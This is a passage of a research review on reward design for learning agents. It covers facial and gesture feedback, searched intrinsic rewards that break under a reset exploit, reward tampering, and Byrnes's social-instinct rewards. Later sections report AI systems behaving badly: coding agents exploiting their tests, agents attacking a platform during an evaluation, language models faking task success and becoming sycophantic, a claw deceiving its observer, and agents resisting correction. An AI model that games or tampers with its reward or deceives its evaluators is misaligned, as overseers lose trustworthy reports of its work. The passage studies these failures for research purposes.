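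Six of the researchers first tried to rank the objects themselves by watching the participants' faces, without knowing which object was which. They scored the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. Their scores averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the highest was clearly better than chance.

The trained mapping did significantly better than chance on new sessions with the same 17 participants (p = 0.002). To improve training, the researchers had also made the network predict gestures they had labelled by hand, but it did better than chance without this too (p = 0.02).

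In the live test, ten new participants each watched one session while the taxi updated its estimate of the matching from their faces and drove accordingly. It earned more than a taxi that moved at random in nine sessions. In seven, the matching with the highest probability at the end was one that leads to the best driving, though that probability was high in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to test friends at home without paying them, so these participants had less reason to care about the result.

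For the last test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort drink cans from other objects. Cui and colleagues averaged the mapping's scores over each movement sequence and over all participants, then ranked eight sequences by the result. This ranking matched the true order fairly well (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034), so the mapping carried over to the new task well enough to show which sequences people preferred. However, the test did not show that the mapping could tell good sequences from bad, because the scores ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163 and had no clear dividing point.

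A mapping from facial expressions to reward, learned from earlier people's expressions, acts like an innate prior for an agent that has never met a person, because the agent has it before it starts learning. The mapping resembles a primary reward function more than prepared learning, since the agent starts with a fixed interpretation of each face. If a new teacher laughs at crashes, the agent may treat crashes as good, and further laughter will reinforce this. Cui and colleagues expect a mapping trained for a particular person to work better.

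They also tested how easily an agent recovers from a wrong belief about the objects. They gave it recorded reactions and started it from each of six sets of beliefs, some of which strongly favoured a wrong order. It found the correct order from four of the six. The hardest mistake to correct was a 90% belief in an order that swapped the roadblock and the parked car, probably because people reacted similarly to small and large losses.

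### Gestures that start without a meaning

A teacher can point to show a robot what to do next, rather than to judge what it has just done. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), the robot can recognize such gestures as instructions but has to learn which action each one refers to. It learns this from a reward it already has. The reward can come from the task or from the teacher, whose nods and head shakes the designers fix at +1 and −1.

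The robot stores a preference for each action in each state, and a separate preference for each action given each gesture. After acting, it adjusts its preference for that action in that state, then makes the same adjustment for the gesture it has most often seen there. For example, if turning left works well where the teacher raised a hand, the robot becomes more inclined to turn left wherever the teacher raises a hand. To choose an action, it follows either the state's preferences or the gesture's, whichever more clearly favour one action.

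These are the numbers of steps within which 99% of simulated training sessions succeeded:

| Source of learning | Object sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 2,476 | about 25,000 |
| Task reward and gestures | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| Teacher's good/bad feedback | 503 | 393 |
| Feedback and gestures | 103 | 39 |

The first figure for sorting makes the robot's performance look better than it was, since it can cover only the 284 sessions out of 1,000 in which the robot found the quickest solution. The results in the table are also for a teacher who made no mistakes. When 30% of the feedback was wrong, the robot needed up to 643 steps to learn sorting with gestures and 4,065 without them. When half was wrong, the feedback carried no information and learning almost always failed. Gestures did more harm than good once about half of them were wrong.

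A robot can also learn the wrong meaning for a correct gesture. In some parts of the maze, two actions were equally good. If the teacher pointed right but the robot found that going down also led to the goal, it could learn that the gesture meant "down". As with sign ambiguity, the reward was consistent with more than one meaning. When the teacher gave instructions in only half of the maze and the robot's only other signal was the task reward, gestures slowed learning, which took about 67,000 steps. Adding the teacher's good/bad feedback solved the problem by showing which of the two actions the teacher meant.

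Najar also taught a real two-armed robot two versions of an object-sorting task, each in four sessions with gestures and four without. In the harder version, gestures cut the average training time from 67 minutes to 31. He gave 466 nods and head shakes per session when he didn't use gestures, and 165 when he did, along with 50 gestures. The robot also spent 10 steps instead of 70 in undesirable situations, such as holding an object in the wrong hand. Najar was the only teacher and knew the system well, so other people might benefit less from it.

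### Robots that ask, and models that have read about people

A robot that can talk can check its interpretation of a face by asking the user. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) trained a model on earlier recordings of people's reactions to robot errors to look for similar expressions. If more than half of a four-second period looks like such a reaction, and the robot has moved within the last three seconds, the robot stops and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" A language model, GPT-4, interprets what the user says, including exclamations that aren't clear complaints. If the user says all is well, the robot temporarily becomes less sensitive to expressions.

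Stiber and colleagues compared this robot with one that waited for users to report errors, with 14 people in each group. When people built a bench with the robot's help, both robots detected every error, but the one that watched faces took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the other. Expressions and exclamations accounted for 38.5% of its detections, and users reported the rest. In a packing task unlike those in the model's training data, expressions and exclamations accounted for 54%, and the average delay was 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.7 for the other robot. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it was wrong and was relieved when it noticed on its own. The robot corrected its errors with pre-programmed movements, so the study does not show that it could have learned a task this way.

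In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects past obstacles by using people's reactions, in the form of brain signals.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and video, may make special training data unnecessary because they have already learned a great deal in training about what expressions and gestures usually mean. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) explores using this knowledge to help a café robot decide which people to approach. This kind of prior resembles Cui and colleagues' mapping but draws on data from far more people.

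It can still fail at perception. *HRIBench* (2025) includes 200 questions about non-verbal cues, for which two of its authors acted out gestures and glances directed at a robot or another person. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, made basic mistakes. Newer models may well do better. Neither study tests whether an agent can learn a task from a model's interpretation of people's reactions.

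### How noisy the reactions are

Timing is one measured source of error. Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because people often see a crash coming. Arakawa and colleagues simulated delays with the same 30/60/10 split as in the TAMER example above, so an agent that credits every signal to its latest action is wrong 70% of the time. Adding the feedback to the task reward sped up learning when there was no delay, but the advantage disappeared when there was one.

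Smiles made up a large share of the gestures in the taxi study but were not strongly linked to gains or losses, whereas nods tended to follow gains and frowns tended to follow losses. Some participants' reactions were hard to interpret, both for the researchers and for the trained mapping. *REACT* (2024) gives preliminary evidence that a person's reaction may also depend on what the robot did earlier.

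Many spontaneous reactions are weak. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, released webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Competing teams had to tell from the viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. The organizers' model, tested on nine people it had not seen, had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, when guessing gives 50%. In a second set of recordings, 29 people watched the start of a scene and predicted whether it would end well or badly. Given one person who expected a bad ending and one who expected a good one, the organizers' model correctly identified which was which about 56% of the time. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organizers on at least one task.

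These low scores may be due as much to the model as to the faces, but they fit the museum results, where accuracy was lowest for visitors who had no leaderboard and no reason to exaggerate.

Finally, people react to things other than the agent. Li and colleagues have not yet tested their network live, partly because a museum visitor might be smiling at something else. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem by seating participants in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. Stiber and colleagues' robot ignores expressions that appear when it hasn't moved recently, which removes some irrelevant reactions but not, for example, a laugh at a joke while the arm is moving. Even an attentive person can be hard to record. *Why the face?* (2025) had to exclude 5 of its 30 participants, including two whose large earrings shook and disturbed the image.

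## Whether searched rewards hold up on new tasks and against exploits

A reward that suits one task may be useless or harmful in another. Cui and colleagues' mapping from faces to reward carried over fairly well from a taxi game to a sorting robot, and Zheng and colleagues' learned reward helped new kinds of agents. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested a searched reward on a task not used in the search, and it helped. Metoyer then gave the agent a shortcut that had not existed during the search, and learning collapsed.

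### Four needs, twelve numbers

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the squares near it and has to find keys, open doors and fetch objects. The task reward arrives only when the agent succeeds, so an untrained agent rarely receives it. The searched rewards add four needs that work somewhat like hunger. A different event relieves each need: seeing a view that is new in the episode, picking something up, putting something down, and opening a box or opening or closing a door.

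Every need *h* can range from 0 to 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. Three numbers describe it:

- The weight *w*, between −1 and 1, sets how much the need matters and whether relieving it is good or bad.
- The relief *s* is how far one event lowers the need.
- The refill rate *g* is how much the need grows at each step, which can be zero.

The agent's total drive *V* is the sum of w × h² over the four needs, and its intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in drive:

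r = V(before) − V(after).

For example, one of the selected rewards has a pickup need with a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup lowers the need from 0.5 to its minimum of 0 and adds 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158 to the reward. Later pickups in the same episode add nothing because the need doesn't refill.

The search set all twelve numbers, including their signs. Half of its 240 candidates came from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation from the region where earlier candidates did best, and the other half were random draws. Metoyer trained agents on every candidate with three random seeds on each of two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. A candidate's fitness was the average area under its learning curves, meaning its success rate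 averaged over all 2 million training steps.

The search took 1,440 training runs. Another 120 runs tested each method's three best candidates on ten new seeds per task, and the best candidate from each method went on to the final evaluation. Before the search began, Metoyer published the code, the settings and the statistical tests planned for that evaluation, which ruled out picking the most favorable comparisons afterwards.

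### High scores that were partly luck

The six finalists scored as follows:

| Found by | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

Every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random one during the search, but the order reversed on fresh seeds. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. For example, if 120 rewards all have a true score of 0.50 and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.08, the highest measured score will typically be about 0.70.

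Luck of this kind would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. The two groups of finalists had different fresh seeds, so one group may have had easier seeds. Still, the search did overrate the selected CMA-ES reward. In the final evaluation, with 20 more seeds per task, that reward averaged 0.593, almost the same as its retest score and well below its search score. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's search was even more prone to overrating rewards because it scored each genome on a single run.

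### A corridor with more doors

The new task, KeyCorridor, has several closed doors. The agent has to enter a side room to get the key, then unlock another door and pick up a ball behind it. Metoyer chose this task by a fixed rule that excluded any on which ordinary agents did very well or learned almost nothing. The comparison included agents with task reward alone, agents with a bonus for views they had rarely seen in the episode, and agents with a hand-designed reward from an earlier study. These are the average learning-curve areas from 20 runs each:

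| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) | KeyCorridor runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward beat the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. Metoyer had predicted all three results. Most agents with the CMA-ES reward learned a good deal but did not solve the task, which required succeeding at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

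The two searched rewards did not differ reliably on the tasks used in the search, but the one found by CMA-ES transferred better to new tasks. A search that scores rewards only on its training tasks can't select for this difference. The comparison covers only one reward from each method, so it doesn't show that CMA-ES generally finds rewards that transfer better.

The CMA-ES reward function rewards the first pickup, drop and change to a door in each episode, while its need for new views slowly refills. Metoyer suggests it works because the training tasks require the agent to fetch a key and open a door. KeyCorridor requires this too, so success there is weak evidence of how the function would do on other kinds of tasks. The individual weights may not mean much either. The CMA-ES function gives its largest reward for putting something down, which makes some sense because an agent can carry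 only one object and must drop the key to pick up the box. But the random-search function slightly penalizes drops and did nearly as well on UnlockPickup.

### Any door, or the right door

The hand-designed reward has refilling needs for new views, pickups and doors. On KeyCorridor, its designer rewarded only two specific events, picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. Agents with this reward solved all 20 runs, compared with 4 for agents with the CMA-ES reward. On UnlockPickup, where any pickup and any change to a door counted, agents solved one run with the hand-designed reward and eight with the CMA-ES reward. The hand-designed reward also used generic events on DoorKey but scored slightly higher than the CMA-ES reward there, so generic events did not always put it at a disadvantage.

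Metoyer offers an untested explanation for the difference on KeyCorridor. Under the CMA-ES reward, the agent earns reward only for the first door it opens. That may be the door to the side room, in which case opening the locked door earns nothing. The hand-designed reward counts only the locked door, and the need to open it keeps growing until the agent does. An experiment that changed only which doors count, or only whether the door need refills, could show which difference matters.

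A specific bias can be very effective if it picks out the right event, but someone has to know which event that is, which reduces the benefit of searching. A generic bias toward keys and doors helped less on KeyCorridor but required no knowledge of that task. The rats' readiness to link taste with illness is somewhere between these two kinds of bias.

### An action that satisfies every need

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, one of which does nothing in these tasks. To test for exploits, Metoyer changed this action so that it reset all four needs to zero, then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. A reset at the start of an episode pays the whole initial drive. With the published weights for views, pickups, drops and doors, that is

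0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.25 × 2.558 ≈ 0.64.

This is also the most intrinsic reward that an agent can collect in an episode. The rewards for successive steps sum to *V*(start) − *V*(end), because the intermediate values of *V* cancel, and *V*(end) cannot be negative because all the weights are positive. A single reset therefore gives as much intrinsic reward as exploring, fetching the key and opening the door could give together.

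The reset also removes the guidance that made the reward useful. Three of the four needs never refill, so after a reset the agent gets no intrinsic reward for the key or the door. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would avoid a reset for 20 steps only about 5% of the time. In most early episodes, the needs would be empty long before the agent reached the key.

Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse, because the reset gave a positive reward. The average area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs solved fell from 20 to 4. Agents with task reward alone had reached 0.286 and solved 8 runs, but that comparison used different seeds and had no planned statistical test. Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), gives stronger evidence that a reward an agent can satisfy without making progress on the task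 is worse than no extra reward. Agents with task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with a hand-designed reward and a reset solved it in 1 of 20 on the same seeds.

Near the end of training, the agents used the reset button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, and their other behaviour was still close to random. They averaged 0.637 in intrinsic reward per episode, slightly more than the 0.592 for agents without the button, which had learned to solve the task.

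### Tampering with the reward

*Reward tampering* means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it or with that process's inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from gaming a reward function, where an agent finds an unintended way to score well while the reward process works as designed. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle gamed its reward function by circling to collect reward for progress.

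Their example of tampering is an agent that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can tamper with the reward function by stepping on tiles that change how much each object is worth, so it can make rocks valuable and deliver both. In another, the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can tamper with the function's input by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Metoyer's reset is also input tampering, because it sets the needs used to calculate the reward to zero without changing the formula.

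Everitt and colleagues propose different remedies for the two problems. An agent can judge its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function it will have later. But such an agent may resist a user's corrections for the same reason, unless it also plans as if its future actions would still follow its current reward function. To guard against false inputs, the reward can depend on the agent's beliefs about the world or on its whole history, instead of on the latest observation. An agent that remembered taping a picture to its camera would then get no reward for the extra diamond. The same idea could work against the reset if a program calculated the needs from a record of what the agent had seen, carried and opened, because a reset would not alter that record.

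In 2019, Everitt and colleagues wrote that most agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously. By 2026, Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* described coding agents that exploit the tests meant to check their work, and OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found similar behaviour when they tested language models in a small world where an agent should water tomatoes but can instead make them look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it observed but 3.41 on a hidden measure of the real task. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward across such worlds, the gap between the two scores widened.

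### Learning failed although solving still paid

Everitt and colleagues analyse what an agent would have reason to do if it could find the best policy. By that standard, Metoyer's agents had a clear reason to solve the task, because solving it earned more reward. With the CMA-ES reward, an agent that never solves DoorKey can earn at most 0.64 per episode. The task reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 640), so an agent that resets its needs and then reaches the goal in a total of 18 steps earns about 0.64 + 0.97 = 1.61, ignoring discounting.

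Metoyer found a short solution to each of 200 room layouts and checked that, under the hand-designed reward, solving the task always earned more reward than any episode without a solution could. In a simplified grid, access to the reset improved the best possible result by as little as 0.012. Yet agents solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

The reward is close to potential-based shaping, with −V as the potential, apart from discounting and the needs left over at the end. Such shaping preserves the best policy but does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. Metoyer suspects that frequent small rewards for resetting overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal. He did not test this, and all his experiments used one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings, so a different algorithm might work better.

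A large enough penalty for pressing the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents with the hand-designed reward solved 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved all 20, although Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. However, a designer can add such a penalty only after noticing the exploit.

### What a search cannot select against

The reset did nothing during the search, so two rewards that differed only in how they responded to it would have had equal fitness. The search may even have favoured vulnerable rewards, because a positive weight for doors made a reward helpful and also made the reset more attractive. A reset at the start gives the agent a quarter of the sum of the weights. Across all 240 candidates, those with a positive weight for doors had an average fitness of 0.351, compared with 0.075 for those with a negative one.

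During the search, agents could also use a different exploit, repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again if the need to pick things up refilled quickly. In Metoyer's earlier study, 18 of 20 agents did this instead of solving DoorKey when trained with the hand-designed reward at one of its faster refill rates. The CMA-ES reward avoids this because its needs for pickups, drops and doors never refill. Selection may have removed the weakness, but one in eight random candidates also has no refill for any of the three needs, so this could be luck.

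Metoyer recommends including known exploits in the worlds where a search evaluates its rewards. Nobody has yet shown that a reward of this form can both help an agent and withstand a free reset. Even if one can, the search would not protect against exploits its designer had not thought of, much as inherited preferences contributed little in Lindström and colleagues' simulation when the danger changed. Blocking one exploit may also lead a capable agent to another. Rogero reports that when developers blocked some of the commands coding agents used to cheat, the agents tried others.

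The evidence for the searched reward comes from one exploit in one small grid world, so other rewards and agents may suffer less.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A search can also go wrong when its fitness function leaves out part of what the designer wanted. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows this with language models that write reward functions for simulated robots. One instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka, an earlier method, improves its rewards using success rates and other numbers. It produced a humanoid robot that threw the package to the target, which the success rate counted the same as pushing it there.

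Their own method, Reward Design Agent or RDA, has GPT-5 split the instruction into steps, watch videos of the trained robot, and revise the reward where a step went wrong. When one robot leaned its torso against the package, the model changed the code so that moving the package forward earned reward only while both hands were touching it. On average, the two methods scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

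| Tasks | Method | Success | Match to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On the humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues' method produced behaviour much closer to the instruction but had a lower success rate. The methods differed less on the shorter tabletop tasks, probably because those tasks leave fewer wrong ways to reach the goal.

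Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged from videos how well the behaviour matched the instruction. RDA also selects its rewards by having a model judge videos, so it may partly have found behaviour that looks right to such models. People can make the same mistake. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it.

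## Whether a built-in bias would make learning from a teacher safer

The simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball fooled its human observer by accident. An agent that finds smiles rewarding would have a reason to repeat any trick of that kind that worked. How much a built-in bias toward a teacher's face helps or harms depends on where the designer puts it. Consider four designs for a household robot:

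- With a fixed reward, a smile is worth +1 and a frown −1 for the robot's whole life.
- With a revisable prior, the robot starts out 90% sure that smiles mean approval and changes its mind if the evidence goes the other way.
- With an attention bias, it learns quickly about faces and slowly about everything else, but starts with no opinion on whether a smile is good.
- With no bias, it learns about faces, lamps and passing cars at the same speed and has no opinion about any of them.

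The comparison below is an analysis with invented numbers, not an experiment. The teacher smiles or frowns after each of the robot's actions. After every 20th action, the robot also gets a known reward of +1 or −1, such as from a press on one of two buttons. This reward matches the teacher's real opinion 80% of the time.

| Design | Ordinary teacher | Reversed signals | Accidental smile | Smile the robot can fake |
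|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Right from the start | Wrong for life | Rewards whatever the robot was doing | Faking can pay better than working |
| Revisable prior | Right from the start | Wrong until known rewards correct it | Weaker evidence, if the robot allows for accidents | No evidence, if the robot knows it made the smile |
| Attention bias | Guesses until a known reward arrives | Same as with an ordinary teacher | Smiles lose some learned value | Fakes lose their value, and real smiles may too |
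| No bias | Slow, and may trust a lamp instead | Same as with an ordinary teacher | As above, but slower | As above, but slower |

### The price of a strong opinion

Each known reward that fits one reading of the smile multiplies the odds of that reading over the other by four. The robot's belief therefore depends only on its starting value and a running tally, which goes up by one when a known reward supports the true reading and down by one when it supports the false one. The tally rises with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. Over a long life, the tally spends an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 periods of 20 actions at zero, the same at each positive number, and 0.25ᵏ/0.6 periods at −*k*.

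A robot with no initial bias misreads its teacher whenever the tally is negative, and guesses when it is zero. If a guess counts as half wrong, this comes to 0.56 + 0.83 = 1.39 periods, or 28 wrong actions. A robot that starts with 90% probability on the correct reading misreads its teacher only when the tally is −2 or below, and takes 3 wrong actions. A robot that starts with 90% probability on the wrong reading doesn't switch to the correct one until the tally reaches +2, and takes 78 wrong actions.

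| Initial belief that smiles are good | Wrong actions, ordinary teacher | Wrong actions, reversed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 28 |
| 90% | 3 | 78 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 144 |
| Fixed | 0 | All of them |

On these numbers, a robot with the 90% prior does better than one with no initial opinion as long as fewer than a third of teachers have reversed signals. The 99% prior is better than the 90% one only if fewer than about 4% do. Replacing the 99% prior with a fixed reward saves a fifth of an action with an ordinary teacher, but with a reversed teacher the robot keeps choosing the wrong actions for the rest of its life. The known reward does not correct this, because −1 after every 20th action does not outweigh +1 after every action.

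The attention bias belongs in the 50% row only if the robot gives proper weight to all its experience. If it instead treats smiles and frowns as opposites and always learns about them at a rate of 0.5, the latest known reward counts for as much as all the earlier ones together. That one reward then decides whether a smile seems good or bad. Since one known reward in five is misleading, the robot keeps misreading its teacher a fifth of the time, however much experience it gains. A high associability for faces should therefore fall with experience.

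### What a bias protects against

The clearest argument for a built-in bias is that it prevents early mistakes. A robot with the right 90% prior avoids about 25 wrong actions, nearly all of them near the start of its life. The benefit is large if a wrong action means putting a hot pan on a child's high chair, and small if it means putting a sock in the wrong drawer. An inherited aversion is useful for the same reason when a danger is often fatal.

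A bias can also keep an agent from confusing approval with disapproval. Xie and colleagues' work on unlabelled feedback showed that an agent can settle on a policy that earns frowns while scoring well on the reward it has inferred. When the data fit both readings of the feedback equally well, even a weak prior breaks the tie. An attention bias doesn't, because it favours neither reading.

An attention bias does protect a robot from coincidences. Suppose that 50 irrelevant things in the house, such as a lamp or a passing car, are each present half the time at random. After five known rewards, the chance that a particular thing was present for every good reward and absent for every bad one is 1 in 32, and the chance that at least one of the 50 matched this way is 80%. A smile, which fails to match the known reward one time in five, matches all five only 33% of the time. A robot without a bias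 will therefore often have better evidence for a lamp than for its teacher's face, and might start switching on the lamp. If it attends only to the teacher's face, voice and hands, and only the face is informative, the chance that an irrelevant cue matches all five rewards falls to 6%.

A fixed reward for smiles doesn't remove this problem. The lamp can still gain learned value if it happens to be on when the teacher smiles. But smiles are much more frequent than known rewards in this example, so the robot soon has enough data to learn that the lamp is irrelevant.

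### Smiles however obtained

The main objection to a fixed reward is that smiles count however the robot gets them. Suppose the teacher now reacts only to finished jobs and a job takes 20 steps. The robot then gets 0.05 smiles per step by working, 0.10 by sitting beside someone who smiles at their phone on every tenth step, and as many as 1 by holding a photo of a smiling face up to its own camera. Using the photo is reward tampering. Flattery is closer to gaming the reward, since the camera records a real smile but the teacher is smiling at something other than the work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in language models, which become wordy and sycophantic when developers optimize them for a learned measure of what people prefer.

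One reply is to limit how much the robot wants smiles, or to give it plenty of them unconditionally. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only while obedience looks like the best way to get food. The training fails if the trainer can't see the dog or if there is spilled food nearby. A well-fed dog might be less distracted. But this approach could suit only an agent that already knows its job and has some other reason to do it. Metoyer's agents, which could satisfy all their needs at will, mostly failed to learn the task.

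Another reply is to have the robot treat smiles as evidence about its work instead of as the thing it wants. Suppose it thinks a job is equally likely to be good or bad, and that its teacher smiles at 90% of good jobs and 10% of bad ones. What it should conclude from a smile depends on how the smile came about:

| Origin of the smile | Chance of a smile if the job is good / bad | Belief that the job is good |
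|---|---|---|
| Teacher looked at the job | 90% / 10% | 90% |
| Teacher may also be smiling at a phone | 91% / 19% | 83% |
| Robot flattered the teacher first | 95% / 60% | 61% |
| Robot held up a photo | 100% / 100% | 50% |

A robot that reasons this way gains nothing from the photo. But this works only if the robot knows these probabilities. If it has never noticed that flattery makes people smile at bad work, it will be 90% sure that a flattered teacher approves, and will conclude that flattery improves its tidying.

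Robots that learn the value of a smile from known rewards have a different protection, because the photo loses its value if nothing good follows it. But a robot that can't tell the photo from a real face will also lose interest in its teacher. At a learning rate of 0.5, two photos followed by no reward reduce a smile's value from 0.6 to 0.15. The protection disappears if the robot can press the buttons itself.

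A second worry is that a bias suited to one population can lead an agent to misread another. Even basic perception may differ between populations. In research quoted in the comments on Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), people from 16 societies looked at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected. The research tested how people see lines, not faces, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

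Making the prior revisable and not too strong only partly answers the objection. If a robot with a 99% prior moved to a place where half of all teachers had reversed signals, it would make 72 wrong actions on average, compared with 40 for a robot with a 90% prior and 28 for one with no bias. But a prior that lowers the average can still leave some teachers worse off. If one teacher in ten is reversed, the 90% prior reduces the average from 28 wrong actions to about 10, but raises the number for the reversed teacher from 28 to 78. A designer could ask each new teacher for a few labelled smiles and frowns, which would take everyone a little time and help the reversed teacher most.

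### Byrnes on rewards that look inside the agent

All four designs judge the robot by what its teacher can see. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, regards this as a basic flaw in most reward functions. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for a field of research into which reward functions, if any, would keep a very capable agent from becoming ruthless and power-seeking. He takes human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly argues that AI research has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but neglected the signals that drive learning.

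Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. He objects that a penalty for lying and stealing is, in practice, a penalty for getting caught. A teacher frowns at a broken cup only after finding it, so the agent can avoid the frown by hiding the pieces as well as by not breaking the cup. Every successful concealment then strengthens the habit of hiding. Non-behaviorist rewards also depend on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes gives curiosity as an example, and the penalty for prediction errors in Sorg and colleagues' Dark Room would also count, because it depends on the agent's own model of the world.

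He illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being that offers him worse and worse deals. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his spouse a bubble tea by vaporizing a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, but he refuses because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward would lack this deterrent.

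Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a mechanism for this kind of compassion:

1. Simple inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of other people, such as faces, voices and eye contact. They make mistakes, much as a spider detector might respond to a centipede.
2. Other circuits learn what tends to go with these signs, so that merely thinking of a person can trigger the same reaction.
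3. The brain turns attention toward the person and adjusts how fast these circuits learn.
4. For a fraction of a second, it stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling it represents at that moment is probably the other person's.
5. If the other person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding. If they are an enemy, it is unpleasant.

Byrnes's proposal differs from all four designs for the robot. It contains an attention bias, but whether a smile is pleasant depends on whether it comes from a friend or a rival. Byrnes also suggests that the brain updates its model of other people only when someone is present, which would explain why people don't gradually unlearn compassion for absent friends. A robot could use the same rule to stop worthless photos from reducing the value it assigns to real smiles, provided that its detector for people did not also respond to photos.

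The mechanism also makes people want approval. People who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you, so you tend to notice their pleasure when it concerns you. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that wanting approval makes people helpful and eager to follow their friends' norms, but also inclined to dodge blame, sugar-coat, lie and flatter. On his account, then, the wish for approval causes much of the trouble that a reward for smiles would.

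It also includes a fake cue that seems to do some good. Byrnes thinks that people get a little reward, perhaps 10,000 times a day, just from imagining how they look to someone they admire, and that this is what pride is. They get this reward without earning anyone's actual approval. But an imagined friend, unlike a real one, can see the hidden cup, so the habit may keep people honest when they are alone.

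Much of this is speculative, and Byrnes says he is least sure of the specific social circuits. Nobody has yet identified the neurons he thinks separate friends from enemies. A commenter on *Social drives 2* doubted that a wish for approval could explain how people began to punish rule-breakers, because before punishment was common, nobody would have known that it showed commitment to a rule or approved of it for that reason. Byrnes replied that anger could have come first from ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters who want different dinners. Once people had learned that anger reveals what someone values, they could have used it to impress others. The commenter found this plausible but wanted to know more about how friends become enemies.

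Psychologists also disagree about how much of this is inborn. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, which could be true on either view. If culture is mostly responsible, giving a robot the right inborn drives would not be enough.

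Another commenter suggested simulating groups of agents and searching, much as the evolutionary studies did, for reward functions that make the agents behave well. Byrnes agreed that trial and error might be the only way to set the strength of each drive. But he thinks theory has to come first, because a search is useless if none of its candidates is good. He also expects the simulated worlds to differ from the real one in ways that matter, so a search could, for example, produce an AI that is compassionate toward other AIs and indifferent to people.

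### What a genome can point to

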